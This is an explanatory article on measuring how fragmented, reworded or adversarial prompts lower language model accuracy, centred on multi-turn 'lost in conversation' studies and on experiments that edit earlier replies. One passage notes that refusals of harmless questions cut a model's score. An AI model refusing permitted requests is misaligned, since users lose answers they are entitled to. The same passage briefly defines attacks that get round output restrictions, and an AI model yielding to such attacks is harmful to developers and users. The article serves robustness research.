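# How adversarial and fragmented prompts degrade language model answers: measurement and defences

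## What degraded performance means and how it is isolated

A large language model is a program that writes an answer to a text request, called a prompt. Whether the answer is right depends partly on how hard the request is and partly on how it is presented. A model that solves a task from a single clear prompt may fail the same task when the wording, order or surrounding text changes. Performance degrades when such a change causes a legitimate request to get a wrong or worse answer.

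If an adult museum ticket costs £12 and children pay half, two adults and three children pay £42. A user can give all the prices and numbers and ask for the total in one message, or open with "How much will our museum tickets cost?" and supply the size of the party, the adult price and the children's discount in three later messages. The full question might also come at the end of a long chat about the plot of a novel, or sit inside a pasted email that mentions last year's price, a discount for pensioners and a friend's guess of £60. The answer is £42 in every version, and most people would work it out without much trouble.

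### What the model reads

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. A chat program sends the earlier turns to the model again with each new message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the input to each turn as the whole previous conversation plus the current message. So the model receives the question about tickets in the same text as the earlier chat about the novel.

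The context is all the text a model reads before it writes its next reply. It includes the conversation's turns, any documents the user attaches and usually a system prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a system prompt as instructions that often come before the model's other input and state what the application is for. The context window is the maximum size of the context, and Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the largest Claude windows hold a million tokens.

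A model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The sampling temperature T sets how random the draw is:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of T = 1, the model samples each token from its own probabilities, and as T approaches 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. At ordinary temperatures, the same prompt can produce £42 on one run and £60 on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of performance.

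Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate work, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, these tokens take up room in the context window, and API users are billed for them but cannot see them. In OpenAI's example of a longer conversation, the system discards the reasoning tokens after each step and carries over only the visible text, so a later turn contains the model's earlier answer without the reasoning behind it.

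### The matched comparison

To show that the presentation of a task caused a failure, an experimenter has to rule out the task's difficulty as the cause. The usual method is to write a task with a known answer in two ways, run the same model several times on each version, and compare the scores. The task's difficulty affects both scores, so a difference between them has to come from the presentation or from chance.

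*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) borrows two terms from cognitive psychology, using intrinsic load for the difficulty of the task itself and extraneous load for the difficulty added by its presentation. Giving the museum sum forty visitors in six fare classes would raise its intrinsic load, while burying it in an email raises only its extraneous load. The paper's benchmark, CogLoadBench, generates each problem from a template and then changes one feature of its presentation at a time. Five open models of modest size scored 88.3% on the math problems and 88.5% when they also had to remember a three-word sequence, so the extra demand did not measurably lower their accuracy. When the problem's sentences were shuffled among those of other problems, accuracy fell from a matched score of 89.5% to 55.1%, which would look like weakness at math without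 that comparison.

Splitting a request over several messages means rewording it, which might lose information. To separate the effect of splitting from that of rewording, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares three conditions. A fully specified prompt holds the original request in one message, a split conversation reveals its pieces one turn at a time, and a listed prompt gives those same reworded pieces as bullet points in one message. The listed prompt kept 95.1% of the original score on average, while the split conversation lost far more, which suggests that rewording was not the main cause of the drop. However, the researchers had already excluded any task whose listed version scored below 80% of the original. This is a sensible way to keep the task fixed, but it makes the 95.1% figure poor evidence that rewording is harmless in general.

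The measured loss also depends on the baseline. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations that switch to a different task, and compared the results with the same question asked with no history. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) instead uses a history of the same kind of task as its baseline. In an invented example, a model scores 80% with no history, 86% after several similar questions and 78% after unrelated ones. The loss is two points against the empty history and eight against the similar one. Someone deciding whether to open a new chat needs the two-point figure. The eight-point figure isolates the effect of changing task, because both conversations have a history.

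*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) isolates the effect of putting several tasks in one prompt by using only tasks that the model had already solved alone. The tasks are joined unchanged, so a failure cannot come from a task that was always beyond the model. However, this kind of filter can select tasks that the model solves only some of the time. A task that a model solves nine times in ten will usually pass a single try, and will then fail one time in ten even if nothing changes. Running the selected tasks alone a second time would show how much of the loss is due to this chance variation.

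Chance also enters through the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between a model's answers to one question from the variation that comes from drawing one set of questions rather than another. Wang's subject is the comparison of two models, but the arithmetic is the same for one model under two presentations A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

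Tasks that are hard under one presentation tend to be hard under the other, so the two sets of scores are positively correlated and the difference between them is less noisy than it would be with separate sets of tasks. Wang compares this to exam marks, which are easier to compare when two students sat the same exam than when they sat exams in different years. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test if the analysis ignores the pairing, 8 points if it uses the pairing, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages over repeated answers. A three-point loss on a hundred tasks, each run once, could easily be due to chance.

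*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reducing noise by collecting repeated answers and advises against lowering the temperature, even though that seems to take less computation. According to Wang's analysis, averaging doesn't change the expected score, whereas a lower temperature can change the quantity being studied.

### Ordinary variation and adversarial search

There are countless ways to present the museum question. An experimenter can average over the ones that users might plausibly write, or look for the one that does the most damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out the distinction for image classifiers. For a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y, the average case is the expected accuracy over corruptions c, such as fog or blur, in proportion to how often they occur:

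E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

The worst case is the accuracy under the most harmful small change δ, tailored to the classifier and no larger than a budget b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Rewordings and stray text play the role in prompt tests that fog plays in image tests. Nobody has a good count of how often people write each kind of prompt, so any average over versions of a prompt depends on the sample.

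Ordinary variation in a prompt can lower accuracy on its own. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tests five open models with five variants of each prompt. On two text-classification benchmarks, moving the instruction away from the sentence it applied to lowered all five models' accuracy, by 6.1 to 47.1 points. The same move made no difference on two reasoning benchmarks.

Worst-case accuracy is stricter than average accuracy because it counts a task as solved only if the model solves every tested variant of its prompt. If s(i, v) is 1 when the model solves variant v of task i and 0 otherwise, average accuracy is the mean of s over all tasks and variants, and worst-case accuracy is the mean over tasks of the smallest s(i, v). *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) presents an early benchmark that adds ten paraphrases to each query and records the worst,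 best and average results across the eleven prompts. Adding variants can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. If a model fails 5% of tasks under each of four variants, its worst-case accuracy is 95% when the same tasks fail every time and 80% when no task fails under more than one variant. Worst-case accuracy is hard to interpret without the number of variants and runs.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related prompts, all easy for people. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single run, but their probability of answering all four prompts in a family correctly on four runs each, sixteen correct answers in all, was 80.5% to 92.4%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on the first measure and 92.4% on the second. If its errors were spread randomly across prompts,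 it would get all sixteen answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power 16), so its errors must cluster on a few prompts.

This measure captures more than the effect of presentation, because some variants change the correct answer as well as the wording. The benchmark also includes only prompts that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed, which moves the collection some way towards adversarial input, meaning text that someone selected or searched for because it makes a model fail. Deliberate search goes much further in that direction, and a failure rate on the prompts it finds shows how bad an answer can get, but not how often a user will meet one. Comparisons also need a fixed reasoning setting, because Gemini 4 Carbon's score on whole families rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort on identical prompts.

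Adversarial text can serve two different aims. NIST uses "integrity violation" for an attack that makes a system do its intended job badly, such as an email doctored so that the model reports £60. It uses "misuse enablement" for an attack that gets round restrictions on what the system may produce, such as a prompt designed to extract text that the developer has blocked, which involves no loss of answer quality. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents, which are models that act through software tools, separating failure at a legitimate task from compliance with a harmful request. The distinction is slightly less clear for refusals. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal to answer a harmless question as a failure, and refusals alone lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on whole families by 4.4 points.

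### Points and relative drops

If a score falls from 90% to 60%, the loss is 30 percentage points. The relative drop is the loss divided by the original score, (90 − 60) / 90, or 33%. Rabanser and colleagues report the ratio 60 / 90 = 0.67 and cap it at 1, so a presentation that raises the score gets the same value as one that leaves it unchanged. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which tests models on altered math word problems, reports both the loss in percentage points and the relative drop.

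Absolute and relative drops are both worth reporting because one task can lose more points than another but a smaller share of its original score. In the split conversations of Laban and colleagues, the older model GPT-4o fell from 93.8 to 67.9 on math problems and from 23.9 to 10.6 on summaries. Math lost about twice as many points (25.9 against 13.3), but the relative drop was twice as large for summaries (56% against 28%). The paper reports an average drop of 39%, but also a 25-point fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of 28%. The 39% is an average of the relative drops on each task, including tasks such as summarizing where scores start low, so it does not mean that a typical score fell 39 points, from 90 to 51.

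### Aptitude and unreliability

A mean hides how much a model's answers vary from run to run. To capture that, Laban and colleagues run each task N times, score every run from 0 to 100, and compute three numbers from the scores S₁ to S_N:

mean: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude: A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability: U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude approximates what the model manages on a good run. Unreliability is the distance between a good run and a bad one.

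Suppose a model answers the museum question ten times from the clear prompt and gets it right nine times, then ten times from the split version and gets it right six times. Each run scores 0 or 100. With linear interpolation, the 10th percentile lies nine-tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest, and the 90th lies one-tenth of the way from the ninth lowest to the highest. The clear prompt gives one 0 and nine 100s, so the 10th percentile is 90, the 90th is 100, aptitude is 100 and unreliability is 10. The split version gives four 0s and six 100s, so the 10th percentile is 0 and the 90th is 100. Aptitude stays at 100, but unreliability rises from 10 to 100 and the mean falls from 90 to 60.

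It is tempting to conclude that the model kept all of its ability and lost its reliability. The full range of outcomes makes that reading less attractive:

| Correct runs out of ten | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When each answer is scored right or wrong, the number of successes on a task determines its mean, aptitude and unreliability. Since the mean already gives that number, the other two measures add nothing for a single task, and they lose much of the information. A fall from eight successes to two in ten runs leaves both unchanged, while a fall from nine to eight raises unreliability from 10 to 100. Chance alone can cause the smaller fall, since a model with a steady 90% chance of success gets eight or fewer right in about 26% of ten-run experiments.

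Other measures of consistency also depend only on how often runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so nine successes in ten runs score 0.64 and six score 0.04. The formulas of Kelly and colleagues need only the number of correct runs for each prompt.

When averaged over many tasks, the percentile measures show how failures are distributed among them. Laban and colleagues give an example with ten tasks, ten runs of each and a mean of 60. If six tasks always succeed and four always fail, average aptitude is 60 and average unreliability is 0. If nine tasks succeed six or seven times in ten and one always fails, average aptitude and average unreliability are both 90. The difference matters to users because retrying a failed task often works in the second case but not in the first. Counting how many tasks had zero successes,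 one success and so on would show the difference just as well.

Percentiles are more informative when answers earn partial credit, as captions and summaries do in two of the six tasks that Laban and colleagues used. Ten summaries that all score 60 have the same mean as five that score 90 and five that score 30, but the first set has an unreliability of 0 and the second has 60. No count of successes would distinguish the two sets.

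## Requirements revealed over several turns

People often leave part of a request out of their first message and add it later. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which annotators were given complete instructions to pass on to a model through a chat window, and conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time. Most benchmarks give the model everything at once, so their scores are weak evidence of how it would perform in the other 66% of cases. To measure the difference, Laban and colleagues took tasks from existing benchmarks and delivered the requirements one at a time. They first posted their results in May 2025 and presented them at ICLR 2026.

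### Cutting up a request

One example from Laban and colleagues is a math problem for schoolchildren. Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the problem is to find how long he needs to have 60 ready for a fight with his sister. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. For the split conversation, Laban and colleagues divided the problem into five pieces. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready, and the other four give the fight with his sister, his rate of 20 an hour, his target of 60 and the melting.

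The researchers made the pieces in four steps. First, a language model picked out the separate units of information in each original instruction, and the researchers dropped any instruction with fewer than three. The model then rewrote each unit as something a person might type in a chat. The first piece always states the overall goal, and the rest have to make sense in any order. Next, the researchers ran the automatic check with the 80% threshold. A model attempted each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times as a listed prompt, and ten times as a listed prompt with every piece after the first shuffled. Both listed versions had to pass. Finally, two of the researchers read every set of pieces and edited or rejected any that seemed unnatural.

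This produced roughly 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks. Four tasks have right or wrong answers: writing a Python function, writing a database query, calling software tools to carry out a request (such as playing two artists' songs for set lengths of time), and solving a math problem. Answers to the other two, captioning a table and summarizing about twenty documents with citations, can earn partial credit.

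### Running and scoring a conversation

In the four right-or-wrong tasks, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It has access to all the pieces and the conversation so far, and is instructed to write short, slightly lazy messages that each reveal at most one piece. It chooses the piece that fits best, so if the model under test asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulator can reply with the target of 60. The model under test receives only the background it needs, such as a description of the database, and is not told that the request will arrive in parts.

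GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven classes: an answer attempt, one clarifying question, several questions, a general discussion, a set of answers that depend on different assumptions, a refusal, or an empty reply. Only answer attempts are scored. Models tend to surround an answer with explanation, so GPT-4o-mini first extracts the answer, and a task-specific program then scores it.

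Suppose the simulator reveals the melting last. A model that has been given only the rate and the target may well answer that Jay needs three hours. The scoring program marks this wrong, and the simulator reveals the melting. The model has to drop its earlier answer and work out that the correct one is five hours. If it does, the conversation ends with full marks. Otherwise it ends in failure, because there are no pieces left to reveal.

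For captions and summaries, the user's messages follow a script, the model revises its text at every turn, and every reply counts as an attempt.

The score of a conversation with n answer attempts is the score of the best one:

S = max(s₁, …, s_n)

This rule favours the split conversation, because the model gets only one attempt with a fully specified or listed prompt. A model that guessed "five hours" before it heard about the melting would get full marks, although a real user might have carried on and been talked out of the right answer. The measured losses are therefore probably smaller than they would be if only the last answer counted.

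The study tested fifteen models, from the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest available in spring 2025. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of the three conditions, except for two models whose context windows were too small for the summary task. This produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. Most tasks fit within 8,000 tokens and none needs more than 20,000, so the known difficulty of very long contexts explains little of the results.

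### Size of the loss

There are 88 combinations of model and task, and the split conversation scored lower than the fully specified prompt in 87 of them. The exception is the captions of Cohere's Command A, which scored 27.7 and 27.9. Averaging the scores of all the models on each task gives the following picture:

| Task | Fully specified | Listed | Split | Relative drop, fully specified to split |
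|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 30% |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 | 59% |
| Tool calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 | 44% |
| Math | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 31% |
| Captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 | 32% |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 36% |

On the listed prompt, models averaged about 95% of their fully specified score, but results differed between tasks. On tool calls and math, nearly all of the loss appeared only when the pieces arrived separately. On Python code, the listed prompt accounted for 6.5 of the 21.5 points lost, so close to a third of the loss came from rewording or the bullet-point format. Small models are also more sensitive to rewording. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku kept only 86% to 92% of their scores on the listed prompt.

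To get the headline figure of 39%, Laban and colleagues divide each model m's split score by its fully specified score on each task t, then average over the K tasks that the model attempted:

R_m = (1/K) Σ_t [ split(m, t) / full(m, t) ]

The average of R_m over the 15 models is 0.61, which is a relative drop of 39%.

The paper's other headline figure, a fall from 90% to 65%, looks very different from the 39% mainly because it gives the loss in points. The averages in the table above fall from 65.7 to 39.3 across the six tasks, a loss of 26.4 points or a relative drop of 40%, so 25 points and 39% are both fair descriptions of the same results. The starting score of 90 is harder to explain. The paper does not say which models or tasks it covers, and even the four right-or-wrong tasks average only 84, falling to 49. The 39% is the better figure to quote because it closely matches the drop calculated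 from the published scores.

A model's score on fully specified prompts was a poor predictor of how much it lost when requirements were revealed over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average relative drops, 35.5% and 37.5%, although their scores on fully specified prompts were far apart. Losses within a single model could also vary widely by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 12 points on Python code (78.0 to 65.6) and 62 on tool calls (95.4 to 33.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro fell almost as far on tool calls, from 97.8 to 36.3, while the weaker Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 95.0 to 71.0.

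Two of the fifteen, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models. Their performance dropped by 36% and 39%, against an average of 39% for the other thirteen. Thinking before each reply helped these two little or not at all, although it could reasonably have been expected to help them notice that a requirement was missing or that a new one overturned their earlier answer. Two models from early 2025 are a small sample, however.

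### Good runs and bad runs

From the fully specified prompt to the split conversation, aptitude fell by about 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, from 23.5 points to 49.9. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly become less reliable and lose only a little ability.

The rise in unreliability removes the advantage in consistency that strong models usually have. With fully specified prompts, the gap between a good run and a bad one was 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for Llama 3.1 8B. In split conversations, every model had a gap of between 44 and 63 points. A user who has learned to trust a strong model on clear prompts could easily trust it too much in a split conversation.

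The claim about ability needs more care, because a model can go from ten successes to two on a right-or-wrong task without any loss of aptitude. The 16% figure shows that few of the tasks became close to impossible when split up, but the average scores show that models solved them much less often.

### The number of pieces

Users may never give a chatbot one fact per message, so Laban and colleagues tested whether models answer well when a request is split into fewer messages, as few as two. They took 31 instructions that each had eight pieces and had GPT-4o merge the pieces into versions with seven, six and so on down to two. They added a one-message version that listed all the pieces, then ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ten times on each of the 248 versions.

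Both models became much less reliable when the requirements were split across just two messages. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two messages and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 32, 45 and 56, with a peak of 65 at three messages. The researchers conclude that the number of messages matters little once the requirements are split, and that a model is reliable only when it receives everything at once.

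That claim seems slightly too strong for GPT-4o. Its score on a bad run (the 10th percentile) was 81 when the requirements came in one message, 38 when they were split over two, and 19 when they were split over eight. The first split caused about two-thirds of the total drop.

The choice of instructions also limits the result. These instructions have eight pieces, while a typical one in the main experiment has three to five, so they are unusually complicated. Even when they are split in two, each message contains several requirements. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large initial drop. They expect a mixture of simple and complex instructions to show a more gradual decline, but a mixture would also make it hard to separate the effect of the number of pieces from that of the task's difficulty. It is still unknown whether splitting a simple request in two makes the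 answer worse, and this is probably the case that matters most to ordinary users.

### Newer models

In early 2026 Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. The headline's "up to" is misleading, since the article compares the 33% with an earlier average. Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation*, mentions the paper's Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026 but gives only the original 39%.

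The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The original 39% loss compares the split conversation with the fully specified prompt, but The Decoder describes the newer figure as a comparison with the listed prompt. Against the listed prompt, the original loss was about 36%. If the article describes the baseline correctly, newer models have improved by three points rather than six.

A later test gives more detail. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the original right-or-wrong tasks and ran them on eight models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a single message to 55.4% when the requirements arrived over several turns, a relative drop of 40%. The original fifteen models lost 41% on the same four kinds of task, but Chen and colleagues score only the final reply, which is a stricter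 rule, so the similar figures do not show that nothing has improved. Results for three of the newer models, with the single-message score first, make the differences between tasks much clearer:

| Model | Python code | Database queries | Tool calls | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 | 95 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 | 98 → 56 |

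The problem has nearly disappeared for these models on Python code, even under the stricter rule. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on conversational and agentic coding may explain this. The losses on the other tasks are still very large.

In the database column, however, five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 split tasks, even though they come from several developers and differ greatly in size. Such close agreement would be surprising if the models were failing for different reasons, so part of the loss may come from something all the conversations share, such as the order of the pieces or a detail of the scoring.

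Another study found much smaller losses. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested several kinds of changing request, including one in which the user only reveals requirements gradually. In that condition, GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% on math problems, from 80% to 76% on database queries and from 86% to 80% on software engineering tasks. Its only large loss was on web research, from 65% to 46%. That figure is doubtful, because GPT-5.5 scored 57% on the same questions when the user also revised details and switched tasks, which ought to be harder. GPT-5.1 lost only 4 points on web research but 22 on software engineering, which had just 50 tasks.

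Differences in conversation design probably explain much of the disagreement. Tack and colleagues use three-turn conversations in which the first message is already fairly complete. For a database query, it specifies which columns to return and how to group and sort them, leaving only the filters for later. In the original experiment, one conversation about a store database opens with a vague request to find large stores and leaves the required column until the end. Tack and colleagues also introduce late requirements with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may help a model recognize that its earlier answer is out of date. The two studies suggest that recent models perform well when a user states the main request properly and adds a couple of details, but badly when the first message leaves most of the task open.

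Losses are also smaller for factual questions. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that require combining several facts, and ran ten models five times on each. Without access to documents, the models' average score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 23 to 19, a relative drop of 17%. With a search system that retrieved passages at every turn, the drop was 11.7% if the search used all of the user's messages and 16.3% if it used only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%, less than half the increase in the original experiment. For some search systems, much of the loss already appeared in the listed version, because the reworded question retrieved worse passages.

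Real users also change their minds, which Laban told The Decoder would probably cause steeper drops. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this, in which the user proposes a change and then rejects it. The correct answer stays the same, but average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4%. Some of that drop came from the longer conversation, since two extra messages that only clarified an existing requirement lowered accuracy to 51.0%. But accuracy also fell, from 91.7% to 84.2%, when the researchers put the whole task in one message with the proposal and its rejection at the end.

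### Conversations with nothing held back

Models do not always give worse answers when a conversation has several turns. Laban and colleagues tried a seventh task, translating German documents into English, in which each message supplied two more sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than when they received the whole document at once. Each sentence can be translated more or less on its own, so a new message adds to the earlier answer without overturning it. The researchers expect large losses only where new information can change the entire solution.

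Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, looked for a subtler effect in open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general chat requests, and placed up to seven related questions before each one. Every question made sense on its own, so the final request didn't depend on the earlier turns. All the models saw the same earlier replies, written by an older version of GPT-4. GPT-4.1 then judged each model's final reply against its reply to the instruction alone. A win rate of 50% would mean that the conversation made no difference.

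In conversation, nine of the ten models won less than 50% of the comparisons with themselves. GPT-5.2 won 47.6%, GPT-4.1 42.0%, GPT-5 Chat 40.2% and Olmo 3.1 32B 34.0%. Only Qwen 3 8B did better in conversation, winning 53.2%.

The effect looks smaller on a second measure in the same study. The judge compared each model's replies, with and without the earlier conversation, against GPT-4's single-turn replies. GPT-5 Chat still lost 5.0 points, but GPT-4.1 lost only 0.9 and Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.4, although it had won just 40.2% of the comparisons with itself. The first measure, unlike the second, doesn't correct for reply length, so a judge's preference for longer answers could explain some of the apparent decline. Win rates also don't measure how much better one reply is than another. A 40% win rate could come from many slightly worse replies or from a mixture of good and bad ones, so these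 figures are not comparable with the losses in accuracy on split requests.

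## Why models do not recover from an early wrong answer

By the last turn of a split conversation, the model has every requirement in its context. It usually answers correctly when the same requirements arrive as a list in one prompt, so something about the conversation must cause the errors. The most likely cause is the text the model added in earlier turns.

### One failed conversation

Laban and colleagues show a conversation in which Llama 3.1 8B works on a baking problem. Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, a normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin has 450. The total is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000 calories.

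The user's first message asks only for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries. Without asking what he baked, the model invents four pastries, including a chocolate croissant with 250 calories and a raspberry mille-feuille with 320, and starts calculating. When the user mentions the cinnamon rolls, the model adds them to "our previous total" as a fifth kind of pastry and guesses 85 calories each. It later adds the muffins as a sixth kind, at 120 calories each. When the user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the normal calories, the model revises the figures for the croissant and the other pastries it made up. After the last two messages, it correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and then 45,000 for the muffins, but it never adds the two and gives 45,000 as its final answer.

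Laban and colleagues attribute the error to the model's early assumptions, which complicated the problem until the model lost track of the original question. This explanation is plausible, but one transcript can't show that the model would have added the two numbers if it hadn't made up the croissant.

### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues searched the logs of their main experiment for more general causes. They propose four: models answer early, rely on their previous answers, neglect the middle turns, and write long replies.

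Models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of a conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. These figures cover only Python code and math, because models nearly always answered from the first turn in the other tasks. The gap is hard to interpret because models may wait longer on some problems than others, and the simulation stops as soon as an answer is right. If the researchers measured progress against the number of actual turns, every correct first attempt would count as late, and part of the gap would come from how the conversations were grouped.

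The researchers infer from the length of answers that models patch their old answers when they should start again. In four tasks, the final attempts in split conversations were typically 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single prompt. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters in split conversations, against 668 with the fully specified prompt. These lengths fit the researchers' explanation, but they don't measure how much a new answer depends on an old one.

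The evidence for the middle turns comes from the summary task, in which new documents arrive at every turn. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, 13% to documents from the first turn, and only 8% each to documents from the second and third. Because the researchers assigned documents to turns at random, this difference shows that a document's position affects how often models cite it. The analysis does not show whether this neglect explains the lower scores, or whether it occurs when each message is a single sentence.

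For each instruction, Laban and colleagues sorted each model's ten runs by average reply length. The runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and those with the longest scored 35.6. Task difficulty can't explain the gap, because the runs compared share the same instruction. But models may well write longer replies because a conversation is already going wrong. The pattern also reversed on tool calls, where the runs with the longest replies scored 50.8 and those with the shortest scored 41.5.

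The evidence for three of the four causes is therefore correlational, and the link between the neglected middle turns and the lower scores is untested. A separate experiment supports the broader idea that small differences in an early reply can change the rest of a conversation. With the temperature set to zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points on fully specified prompts but 29.7 points in split conversations.

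### Removing the model's replies

A better test of whether past replies do harm is to keep the user's messages, change the replies, and have the model answer again.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, on the 103 split math problems. When they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder, accuracy partially recovered.

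In one of the recovered problems, John has an 80-foot tree and can use 80% of it. He cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes five planks from each log and sells the planks for $1.20 each. The correct result is 16 logs, 80 planks and $96. When Qwen3-4B had been given only the tree's height, it assumed that the trunk was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It used that volume in each of the next four turns and arrived at 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and $97.80. Without its earlier replies, it answered $96.

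The invented diameter does not affect the answer, although Huang and colleagues attribute the error to it. The logs are as wide as the tree, so the diameter cancels out. The model made an arithmetic slip when calculating the volume of that cylinder, which is about 43.6 cubic feet and was not needed to solve the problem. It then failed to go back and check, even when it got a fractional number of logs.

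Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using all six of the original tasks and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 2,973 finished split conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models had scored an average of 0.186 lower in the split conversations than with the fully specified prompt, so replacing the earlier replies recovered only about 15% of the loss.

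This average is small because large gains and large losses offset each other. Scores on tool calls rose by 0.223, and all five models improved. Scores on Python code fell by 0.133. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 across all tasks. On tasks scored as right or wrong, the edit corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers (51%) but made 195 of 1,329 right answers (15%) wrong.

Some of those answers would have changed on any second run, so Li and colleagues took 40 Qwen3-14B conversations that had gone badly and regenerated the last reply both with and without the edit. The edited versions scored 0.358 higher, so past replies did harm in those cases. The benefit was not due to a shorter context. In a set of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with a single "Acknowledged" and 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of the original reply.

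Researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had scored worse than the fully specified prompt. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. Chance could explain some of these improvements, because each conversation had about six opportunities to improve and a low original score. In a smaller test that compared 219 such replacements with unedited reruns, 57 raised the score, 35 lowered it and 127 made no difference. Early replies were only slightly more harmful than late ones, so the first wrong answer does not seem to be uniquely damaging.

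### Planting a wrong answer

In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of an early wrong answer, using questions about short videos. The user gives one true clue per turn about an object or moment in the video, and the video stays in the context throughout. The researchers edited these conversations in several ways. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, on 3,218 questions.

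| Model | Unedited split conversation | Replies deleted | Replies replaced with "Noted." | Full question restated at the end | Wrong guess planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 46.2 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 17.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 8.9 |
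| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

With a planted wrong guess, the five open models lost between 12 and 29 points, but GPT-4.1 lost only 2. Deleting the replies helped all six models.

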